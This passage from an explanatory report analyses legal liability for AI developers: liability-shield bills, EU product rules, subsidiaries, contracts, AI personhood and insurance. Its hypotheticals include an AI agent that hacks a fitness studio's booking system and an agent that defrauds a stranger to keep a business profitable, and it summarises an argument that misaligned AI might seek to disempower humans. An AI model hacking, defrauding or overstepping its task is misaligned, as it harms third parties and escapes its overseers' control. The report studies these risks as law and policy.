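The studies in the table are also limited because they examine increases in liability for companies that already faced some. A manufacturer that expects to pay for many injuries may have already made the cheapest safety improvements, so a further rise in lawsuits might change little. Removing liability altogether could have a larger effect, which these studies did not test.

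### Who can still prevent the harm?

When lawmakers shielded the makers of old aircraft and implant materials, someone else still had the means and a reason to prevent accidents. An owner can have a plane inspected, and a pilot can decide not to fly at night. A device maker chooses its materials, tests the finished implant and remains liable for it. Parents, by contrast, cannot make a vaccine safer. When Congress limited vaccine makers' liability in 1986, it set up a compensation scheme for victims, but vaccine safety still depended mainly on the manufacturers and the FDA.

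The buyer's knowledge also matters. Federal investigators look into every civil aircraft accident, so a buyer can learn a lot about a model's record. A device maker can test a polymer before using it. Patients who received Vitek's implants could neither look up such a record nor test the product, and their surgeons liked it until it started to fail.

Vitek's case also shows the risk of relying on a regulator's approval alone. The FDA approved the jaw implant after expert panels reviewed scientific reports and trial results, but at the time it did not require the strict proof of safety that it later demanded for such devices. If that approval had shielded Vitek from lawsuits, the company would have had even less reason to look for problems that the trials had missed.

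Polinsky and Shavell themselves see a stronger case for liability when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or people who live near a chemical factory that explodes. Pollution from a chemical plant can harm neighbours who are not its customers, while an accident in a small aircraft endangers the pilot flying it. This difference may help to explain why small aircraft had fewer accidents after 1994, while Akey and Appel found that chemical plants did less to prevent pollution after their parent companies gained protection.

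The fitness studio is in the same position as the fishermen. Giving AI developers immunity for the studio's losses would remove liability in a case where even these two sceptics think the argument for liability is stronger.

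## Which laws and contracts move liability off AI developers, and which keep it there?

As of December 2026, no federal law gives AI developers general immunity when their systems injure someone, so the fitness studio could still sue the developer for negligence. Its chances are hard to predict. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Legislators have proposed laws that would shield developers from such claims and others that would make the claims easier to win, but few have passed.

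| Measure | Effect on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield from many catastrophic claims | Sent back to committee in May 2026 |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Shield when professionals use the AI | Introduced in June 2025 |
| White House advice to agencies | Limits on regulatory penalties | Reported in November 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | New federal product liability claims | Introduced in September 2025 |
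| CLAIM Act (US House) | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft released in October 2026 |
| California AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted on its own | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective software | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Limits on avoiding liability through contracts or affiliates | Vetoed in September 2024 |
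| Ohio HB 469 | No legal personhood for AI, and some veil-piercing | Introduced in September 2025 |

The bills before Congress lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### What would SB 3444 protect?

The Illinois bill covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train. It protects them only when the harm passes the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, and happens in one of two ways. Either the model helps someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it does something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. A huge hack by an AI agent could qualify, but a medical model giving thousands of patients the wrong advice probably would not. Deployers and users could still be liable, because the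 bill protects only developers.

The shield doesn't cover reckless developers, roughly those that ignored a serious risk they knew about. Developers must also publish their safety protocol and test results, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly sets no minimum standard for the tests. The protocol has to state whether outsiders will assess the model, and the developer can say they won't. The developer has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it could apparently stop monitoring the model afterwards and keep the shield, as long as this wasn't reckless. It doesn't have to publish anything about a model if it foresees no material difference in risk between that model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

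The thresholds could also penalise a developer for limiting the damage. Suppose a negligent developer's agent causes $1.2 billion of property damage in a hack. The shield applies, so the developer owes nothing. If an emergency shutdown system had kept the damage to $900 million, the harm would have been too small for the shield, and the developer would have owed all of it. With a 1% chance of such a hack, installing the system would add $9 million to the developer's expected damages. Without the bill, it would reduce them by $3 million. Few developers could predict the damage precisely enough to plan around the threshold, but the bill would still give them a financial reason not to install such a system.

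### The argument over SB 3444

OpenAI says the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and it hopes state laws will inform a national framework, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Supporting the bill was a change of strategy for OpenAI, which had mostly opposed bills that would have made developers liable, according to a Wired story quoted in *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

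Supporters of liability shields usually argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage innovation. Lawsuits can have this effect even on a company that wins in court, as DuPont's withdrawal from the implant market shows. Supporters also argue that a developer should not be liable for what users choose to do. That argument makes some sense when a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon, although the developer's safeguards affect how easy that is. It makes much less sense when a model, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it, because no user is in control. SB 3444 would shield the developer in both cases.

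Immunity could also be the "carrot" for disclosure that Americans for Responsible Innovation described, because a developer that fears lawsuits may prefer not to write down what its tests found. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune that SB 3444 gives developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement.

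Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objects to the standard of fault in SB 3444. She says that the law typically makes companies pay for harm caused by their highly dangerous activities, whatever their state of mind. SB 3444 would instead protect a developer even if it was negligent. It could also protect a developer that avoided finding out about a danger, because recklessness usually requires some awareness of the risk.

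Anthropic opposed the bill too, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill, which would leave developers liable for smaller harms and reckless conduct. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it would have qualified for the same shield, so it was arguing against its own financial protection. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project told Wired that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question did not mention the conditions a company would have to meet to be exempt.

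SB 3444 went back to the Assignments committee after missing a series of deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. In early July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315. It increases transparency and accountability requirements for AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the Daily Herald reports. Illinois therefore got much of the disclosure that supporters of SB 3444 had offered, without protecting developers from liability.

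SB 315 doesn't itself give injured people a right to sue, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out, but it doesn't grant developers immunity either. The studio could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and might use the developer's published safety plan as evidence of what the developer should have done.

Another Illinois bill would have moved liability in the opposite direction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced a day after SB 3444, would allow claims against developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product or deliberately misused it.

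### Shields for professional tools and incident reports

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers civil immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI tools. Developers would have to publish technical information about their models, and would lose immunity if they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to unbounded legal risk "even when trained professionals are using these tools", NBC News reported.

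This resembles operator liability in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where the doctor uses the AI carefully but the developer has no reason to make improvements the doctor can't see. The publication requirement could help if it let doctors judge how reliable a tool is in their own work. A general description of the model would not be enough.

The White House proposal concerns penalties from regulators. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force warned developers to disclose security incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. At a closed meeting on 12 November, however, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months or more to encourage the companies to report serious incidents, according to an unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The officials worried that agencies' old standards for taking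 action over cybersecurity incidents discouraged companies from sharing information.

A limit on regulatory penalties would not stop the fitness studio from suing. It might also produce few reports if developers expect victims to use them in court. Its effect on safety is uncertain because reports could help other developers avoid the same failure, but lower penalties make each failure cheaper for the company that caused it. Agencies could reduce this problem by offering the limit only to companies that report promptly and fix what went wrong.

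### Bills that would make developers pay

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would let victims sue AI companies for product liability under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Victims could argue that a developer designed its system badly, gave too little warning of its dangers or broke an explicit promise about it, and they could also bring strict liability claims.

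A deployer could be liable if it misused the system or changed it without permission. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that otherwise the deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it, as long as the developer was available and solvent. This is the reverse of Hay and Spier's residual liability, in which the manufacturer pays what the customer can't. Deployers would have a reason to avoid developers that might go bankrupt and leave them to face the claim.

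The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) also addresses two ways of avoiding liability. One part covers "unconscionable" limits on liability, such as unfair terms that a developer imposes on its deployers. Another would bar foreign developers from deploying AI systems in the United States unless they appointed an American agent to receive lawsuits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier. That could help past victims, but it can't change how carefully developers built the systems that harmed them.

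The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is closer to the studio's case. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft on 7 October 2026 to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Also on 7 October, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

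Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's position on regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). But the administration does not oppose liability in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

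Those laws already give victims some help. A court let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The studio would still have to prove its claim, and the developer could still argue that someone else was at fault.

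A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, would classify the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. The bill would also let courts hold the companies involved jointly and severally liable, so the developer might have to pay whatever the deployer couldn't.

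### Would Congress override state claims?

Most American accident law comes from the states, so a federal statute that overrode it could shield developers without mentioning immunity. The 2026 House and Senate drafts differ in how much of that state law they would override.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would for three years block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use and deployment (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The studio's complaint could be about development, since it might blame the way the developer trained its model. However, the draft would preserve ordinary tort claims, including product liability, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion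 Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass even the House.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states offer more protection than the federal law. A clause preserving general state law may still allow many other claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

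Another group of senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, has been negotiating a bill that would require the leading developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The group had not published any text by mid-September (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so the bill's effect on tort claims was unclear. If the final text didn't mention tort claims, courts would have to decide whether a negligence lawsuit counts as a state AI law. Freight brokers and crash victims spent years arguing over a similar question before *Montgomery*.

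### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, they may have to rely on older national rules.

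When a company builds a developer's model into its own product, the model counts as a component. If a defect in the model makes the product defective, the victim can claim the full damages from either company. Courts can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology makes it too difficult to prove. In most countries, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

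No contract can exclude or limit the victim's rights under the directive. The companies can divide the cost between themselves, but the directive specifically allows a manufacturer to give up its right to reimbursement from a software supplier only if that supplier is a small business. This exception could protect a start-up that supplies software to a car maker, but not a leading AI developer.

The fitness studio would get nothing under these rules. The directive compensates only individuals, for injuries, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A person might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photos, but a business that lost its customer records would have to rely on ordinary national law. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence easier to prove in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

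### Stopping developers from hiding behind contracts and subsidiaries

California's SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the most expensive AI models for breaking the bill's safety rules. It would also have voided any contract term that shifted the resulting liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

The bill would also have required courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies if they had designed their structure "purposely and unreasonably" to limit or avoid liability and that structure hindered the recovery of damages or penalties. All the affiliates would then have been jointly and severally liable. Suppose a developer puts its riskiest agent into a subsidiary with $2 million, and the agent causes $50 million of harm. Under the usual veil-piercing test, the state would have to show that the parent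 dominated the subsidiary. Under SB 1047, it could have focused on why the group set up the subsidiary and whether that choice caused the $48 million shortfall.

Proving the purpose might still have been difficult, because corporate groups often have ordinary business reasons for setting up separate companies, as shipowners do. The clause also covered only violations of the act, so it would not have helped the studio with a private negligence claim. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it targeted models for their size and cost without considering where people used them. A year later, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't include the clause.

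Other states have tried to stop anyone from treating an AI system as the responsible party. Idaho and Utah already deny AI legal personhood. Without such a rule, a future legislature could let an AI agent own property and answer for its own debts, and the agent might then work like a subsidiary with no assets to pay claims.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would ban AI personhood and let courts pierce the corporate veil, making a parent company pay for AI harms if it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to escape liability. The owner or user of an AI system would be responsible by default, but developers would be liable when a defect or their own negligence caused the harm.

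### What developers' contracts say

Standard terms limit what a customer can recover from the developer. In the business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025, the limit was generally what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the company behind the booking assistant had paid $20,000 for the model in that period and then had to compensate the studio, it could usually recover no more than $20,000 from the developer. For individual users, OpenAI's limit was $100 or the amount paid over 12 months, whichever was greater.

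The contracts also required customers to cover some of the claims other people bring against the developer. OpenAI's terms included claims related to the customer's own applications, which would probably include the studio's claim over the booking assistant. Anthropic's terms were narrower and focused on data the customer supplied and uses that broke Anthropic's rules. A customer that followed those rules might therefore owe Anthropic nothing if the model unexpectedly hacked a booking system.

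For copyright claims, the developers took on the liability instead, as Microsoft had in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that their services infringed someone's intellectual property, subject to exceptions. Google made similar promises about its training data and the output of some of its AI products.

The standard terms made no similar promise to cover claims from strangers whose systems a model had hacked. This may be because copyright claims usually come from known types of plaintiffs over known types of material, while the damage from a hack is much harder to predict. Customers may also worry less about strangers' losses than about being sued over text or images they publish.

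None of these terms bind the studio, because it never agreed to them. American courts long ago abandoned the idea that a manufacturer owes a duty of care only to its direct customers. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals held Buick liable to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer and was injured when a defective wheel collapsed. The studio could rely on the same principle.

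The contract matters only when the developer seeks reimbursement, so it weakens the developer's incentive most when the customer can afford to pay. With an indemnity from the three-person company, the developer would still have a reason to prevent most of the studio's loss. An indemnity from a large bank might remove that reason, but a bank also has much more power to demand evidence of testing before it signs.

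## Do the lessons from ships, trucks and mines apply to AI developers?

A shipping group can put a tanker into a separate company and leave that company to maintain the ship and train the crew. An AI developer cannot hand over safety as easily, because it makes many of the important safety decisions before anyone else uses its model. A subsidiary with little money would therefore probably protect a developer from liability less than it protects a shipowner. But a statute that protected the developer itself could do more harm than one that protected a shipowner, because nobody downstream can redo the model's training.

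### Five points of comparison

| | Ships, trucks and mines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the main precautions? | Mostly the company that runs the ship, truck or mine | The developer, though deployers decide what an agent can access |
| Can the risky asset go into its own company? | Yes, often one ship or mine at a time | Yes, but the developer still trained and tested it |
| Can the downstream party pay? | Often only up to its insurance or bond | Anything from almost nothing to billions of dollars |
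| Could the harm exceed the parent's assets? | Rarely, if the parent is one of the largest groups | Yes, in a catastrophe |
| Can customers see how safe it is? | Partly, through inspections and accident records | Common failures yes, rare ones hardly |

The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes the leading developers as having exclusive control over design choices. That is broadly true of the model itself, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's data. The developer's control also depends on how it releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut customers off, but one that lets people download the model has about as little control over the copies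 as an aircraft maker has over old planes.

Putting each tanker in its own company keeps claims from an accident on one ship from reaching the group's other ships. Ten subsidiaries running the same AI model would have less separate risks, because they would share the model's flaws. An attacker who found a way to make the model delete customers' data could do so at all ten at once. Splitting the business into separate companies would still limit how much victims could collect from each.

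An oil company that hires a tanker can send an inspector aboard, but an AI agent's work may be harder to inspect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI work is becoming much cheaper to produce but not much cheaper to check. The first popular AI products chatted, made images and wrote short pieces of code, all of which a person could check in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks cost more to check, so a company may profit from using an agent unchecked and letting other people bear the risk. Having a second AI system check the first can give false confidence if both miss the same errors. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often companies skip the checks.

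Outside testers could inspect AI models as port officials inspect ships, but they are less independent. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the main testing organisations and still largely staff them. Testers also need the developers' permission to examine the models, which gives them a reason not to offend the developers.

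### A subsidiary with little money

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion trains a model and licenses it to its own subsidiary, which has $20 million. The subsidiary runs the model, signs up customers and watches for misuse. An agent running on the model then does $500 million of damage to other companies' computer systems.

The subsidiary can pay $20 million. To collect the other $480 million, the victims could try to pierce the corporate veil, but courts would probably not allow that just because the subsidiary lacks money. The victims would do better to claim that the parent itself was negligent when it trained and tested the model.

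The parent and the subsidiary would therefore have very different reasons to take care. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 2% a year. The parent could cut it to 1% with better tests, and the subsidiary could then cut it to 0.5% with better monitoring. Suppose also that a company owes nothing if it takes its own precaution, and that victims can always prove negligence if it doesn't.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected harm prevented | Expected damages the company avoids |
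|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the parent | $1 million | $5 million | $9.6 million |
| Monitoring by the subsidiary | $1 million | $2.5 million | $200,000 |

The parent has a strong reason to run the tests, and would still run them if victims had only slightly more than a 10% chance of proving negligence. The subsidiary would skip the monitoring, although monitoring prevents more harm than it costs. The parent could take over the monitoring, but it might then become liable for doing it badly, which is the problem parents of chemical and mining companies face.

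The parent could try to protect itself further by having the subsidiary train the model too. But then the subsidiary would own a valuable model, which victims could seize. If the parent moved the model out of the subsidiary to prevent this, a court would have a better reason to pierce the veil. The plan might still work if the accident itself made the model worthless, or if the subsidiary had already paid its profits to the parent.

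### Small independent deployers

Now suppose the developer licenses its model to 1,000 independent companies like the one behind the booking assistant, each with $100,000. Each has a 5% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. For $10 million a year, the developer could run tests that cut that chance to 1% for every company, which would prevent $40 million of expected harm a year.

If only the deployers are liable, the tests save each of them $4,000 a year, because none can lose more than $100,000. Even if they could all see that the developer had run the tests, together they would pay at most $4 million extra for the model, so the developer would skip the tests. If the developer had to pay the $900,000 in damages that each deployer couldn't pay, the tests would save it $36 million in expected damages, and it would run them.

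With 3,000 deployers, however, even a shielded developer could charge up to $12 million extra and cover the cost of the tests. A truck owner has to maintain every truck, but a developer can improve a model once for all its customers. This makes the deployers' lack of money less of a problem for AI than for trucking, as long as deployers can see the improvement, which they often can't when the failures it prevents are rare.

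Courts can't reach the developer by piercing the corporate veil, because the developer doesn't own the deployers. Vicarious liability would not help much either. Ramakrishnan explains that it would cover an AI agent only while the agent was acting on the developer's behalf, which ends once someone else has downloaded the model and controls it. The agent's conduct would also have to be related to its task. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds an unrelated stranger along the way, a court might well decide that neither the user nor the developer is vicariously liable.

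The victims would therefore have to sue the developer for its own negligence. But courts generally do not make a careless company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss, as the Baltimore dockworkers found. In Ramakrishnan's example, a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds someone to do so. Under the usual rule, the victim has no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer never tested the agent for fraud.

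Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Juries would also be allowed to infer negligence from such behaviour without further evidence. Both changes would help the fitness studio, because breaking into its booking system would be a crime if a person did it.

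Both structures are hypothetical and don't describe any particular developer. Start-ups do build products on other companies' models, but developers have ordinary commercial reasons to sell to them. A subsidiary would not by itself prove that a developer was trying to avoid tort claims. Proving this would require evidence of why the developer created the subsidiary and how it chose the amount of money to leave there.

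### Could the AI system itself be the defendant?

If an AI agent were a legal person, victims could sue it directly, but it would have only the assets it had received or earned. No AI system has this status yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the airline's chatbot as responsible for its own statements. But the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that an AI system could direct a limited liability company under existing statutes, if the company's operating agreement gave legal effect to the system's decisions.

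Supporters of AI personhood mostly have aims other than protecting developers. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, worry that future AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's. They argue that under current law, the best strategy for both people and such systems would be to disempower or destroy the other side. They propose letting these systems make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs, so that both sides could gain more from repeated trade than from conflict. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so the threat of damages might deter it.

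Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more practical case. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Courts face a similar problem when a ship's owner is hidden behind foreign shell companies, and maritime law lets them seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an agent's money in the same way, and that the law could require agents to have funds or insurance for this purpose. They compare this to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund.

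Critics worry about that cap. Suppose the booking agent were a legal person with $50,000, and the studio could sue only the agent. The studio would recover 5% of its $1 million loss, half of what it could have collected from the three-person company. If the developer decided how much money to give the agent, it would in effect set its own liability cap. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that advisory bodies in the European Union rejected a proposal for AI personhood partly because of this moral hazard.

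Seizing an agent also hurts its owner much less than seizing a ship does, because the owner may be able to start a new copy, whereas a shipowner who loses a $40 million tanker has to buy another. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens under a new name, as chameleon carriers do in trucking. They suggest registering agents and making it harder for them to return under new identities.

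AI personhood would not have to shield the companies behind an agent, because a law could make the agent liable in addition to them. Leibo and colleagues assume that the companies providing the underlying models are already accountable. A court could also disregard an AI system's corporate form, as it can pierce a company's veil, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). But victims would then have to pass another difficult legal test. Personhood makes most sense for an agent whose owner nobody can find. Where a solvent developer was at fault, making the agent liable instead would weaken the developer's reason to take care.

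### Where does the AI's share of the blame go?

Jurors may want to blame an AI system even though it cannot pay. In a November 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 American mock jurors each judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault.

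In the main results, 36% of the participants who passed attention checks gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They blamed it in about 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Altogether, 97 judgments blamed the AI.

How much of that blame counts as having moved to users and victims depends on who should have received it. One participant first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If deployers should answer for their own systems, the AI's 15% should have gone to the deployer, raising its share to 55%. By that standard, some of the AI's fault moved to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

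Another approach is to scale up everyone's share in proportion, which would give the victim about 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the user or the victim received more than their proportional share. The participant in the example gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so removing the AI system reduced the deployer's share.

The study had no comparison group that answered again without the new instruction, so some participants might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked twice. Unlike real jurors, the participants also didn't discuss the cases with each other.

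In a third round, the researchers explained some of the rules that turn fault into damages. Under some of these rules, a small change in fault can leave a victim with no damages or make a deployer owe the full amount. Participants who learned about such a rule crossed its threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not. Nguyen and colleagues therefore think lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. That would help victims when blame has moved to a user who can't pay, but not when it has moved to the victims themselves.

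### Why might a shielded developer still take care?

A developer that victims cannot sue still has a reputation to protect. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several studies, which found that the risk of bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the damages did. But because much of the bad publicity comes from lawsuits, concern for reputation may not keep developers as careful without liability. For example, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, is suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before Google's, and that its chief executive overruled safety staff who wanted more time. A liability shield that blocked such lawsuits would make it easier to keep allegations like these out of the news.

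Customers care most about their own safety. Ramakrishnan notes that car makers often put passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', and expects many AI developers to favour their users over strangers. A developer might therefore work hard to stop its agent from deleting customers' files, but do less to stop it from breaking into a fitness studio's booking system.

Regulators can make rules for developers whether or not victims can sue. California and New York require large developers to have safety plans for catastrophic risks, but the developers write the plans themselves. Rules aimed at catastrophic risks may also do little about smaller harms like the studio's.

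Staff and founders may also care about safety for its own sake. But if the allegations against OpenAI are true, managers can overrule worried staff, and founders can be sincere and still wrong about the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release their models may be those that most underestimate the danger. They make this point about the limits of tort law, but it applies at least as much to a company that relies on its founders' judgment.

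Personal convictions may matter most for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer, since liability gives it too little reason to prevent them. Such convictions are less likely to make a company delay a model that might cause a fitness studio to lose $1 million, but liability does give the company a reason to prevent that loss.

### How much can tort law do?

Scholars who want developers to be liable disagree about how much liability would achieve. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give it a supporting role and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature, and that governments should build on tort law instead. By 2026, he had concluded that regulation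 was urgently needed, because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about negligence. Weil argues that it fails when a model does something harmful that no known precaution could have prevented, because a court cannot say what the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent if the remaining risk is unreasonably large. If courts accept that argument, negligence could discourage some risky releases that it otherwise would not.

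Weil accepts that even strict liability has limits. It does not reward a developer for safety research that mainly helps its competitors, so he suggests prizes and public subsidies. Victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in their country, and strong liability in one country could push development into others. Liability also has little influence on government officials, who respond more to politics than to damages.

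Liability can even make a developer less careful, through what Ramakrishnan calls a gamble for resurrection. Suppose a developer has already caused more harm than it can pay for, but the case has not reached judgment. It will go bankrupt unless it earns a lot of money quickly, and it has little left to lose if it causes another disaster, so it may rush out a risky new model.

Ramakrishnan is also concerned that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models' dangers, since victims could use the results in court. This may be the best safety argument for a liability shield, but a shield would also remove much of the financial reason to fix whatever the developer found. He would instead require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. He also suggests that legislators consider making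 directors personally liable for some catastrophes if their company had not hired independent auditors. Directors could not avoid that liability by moving the model into a subsidiary with no money.

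## Can insurance, bonds or shared liability restore the incentive?

Suppose a deployer with $10 million builds a product on a developer's model. The product has a 1% chance each year of doing $500 million of harm to strangers. The deployer could halve that chance by spending $1 million a year on monitoring. The developer, worth $50 billion, could also halve it by spending $1 million a year on extra tests. Either precaution alone would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year, and adding the other would prevent a further $1.25 million.

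If only the deployer is liable, neither company has much reason to act. Monitoring saves the deployer $50,000 a year in expected damages, because the deployer can't lose more than its $10 million, and the tests save the developer nothing. Legislators could require the deployer to have insurance, more assets or a bond. They could also make someone else, such as the deployer's shareholders or the developer, pay the $490 million that the deployer can't.

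### Compulsory insurance

If the deployer must insure the $490 million it could not pay, a premium that just covers expected claims would be $4.9 million a year, or $2.45 million if the deployer monitors its product. Monitoring would then save the deployer $2.5 million a year, counting the lower risk to its own $10 million, so it is well worth the cost.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the deployer is monitoring. If it can't, it charges $4.9 million either way, and monitoring again saves the deployer only $50,000. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the premium can weaken the incentive further. After paying the premium out of its $10 million, the deployer has only about $5 million left to lose, so monitoring saves it about $25,000.

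Compulsory insurance can still stop some harmful products when the insurer can't observe care. If the product earns $2 million a year, an uninsured deployer will sell it because it expects to pay only $100,000 a year in damages, but it would not sell it if it first had to pay a $4.9 million premium. Shavell notes that the premium could also exclude people who can't afford it but whose activity is worth the risk. This is less of a problem for companies that can borrow against their future profits.

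### Minimum assets

Legislators could instead require a company to have a minimum amount of assets before it deploys the model. A deployer with $500 million would monitor its product without an insurer having to check. But the rule would keep poorer deployers out of the market, including those with unusually careful founders or very useful products, without making them more careful.

In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing 100 in harm, however careful people are. It is worth 15 to a third of the population and 5 to the rest. Since the expected harm is 10, only the first group should take part. Requiring participants to have at least 50 in assets keeps the second group out, because they would expect to pay at least 5 in damages. But it also excludes everyone in the first group who has less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full harm would let them take part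 if they could afford a premium of about 10.

In Shavell's model, the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm a company could cause. A company that can pay $490 million of a $500 million loss already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding it would prevent very little harm and might deprive society of a useful product.

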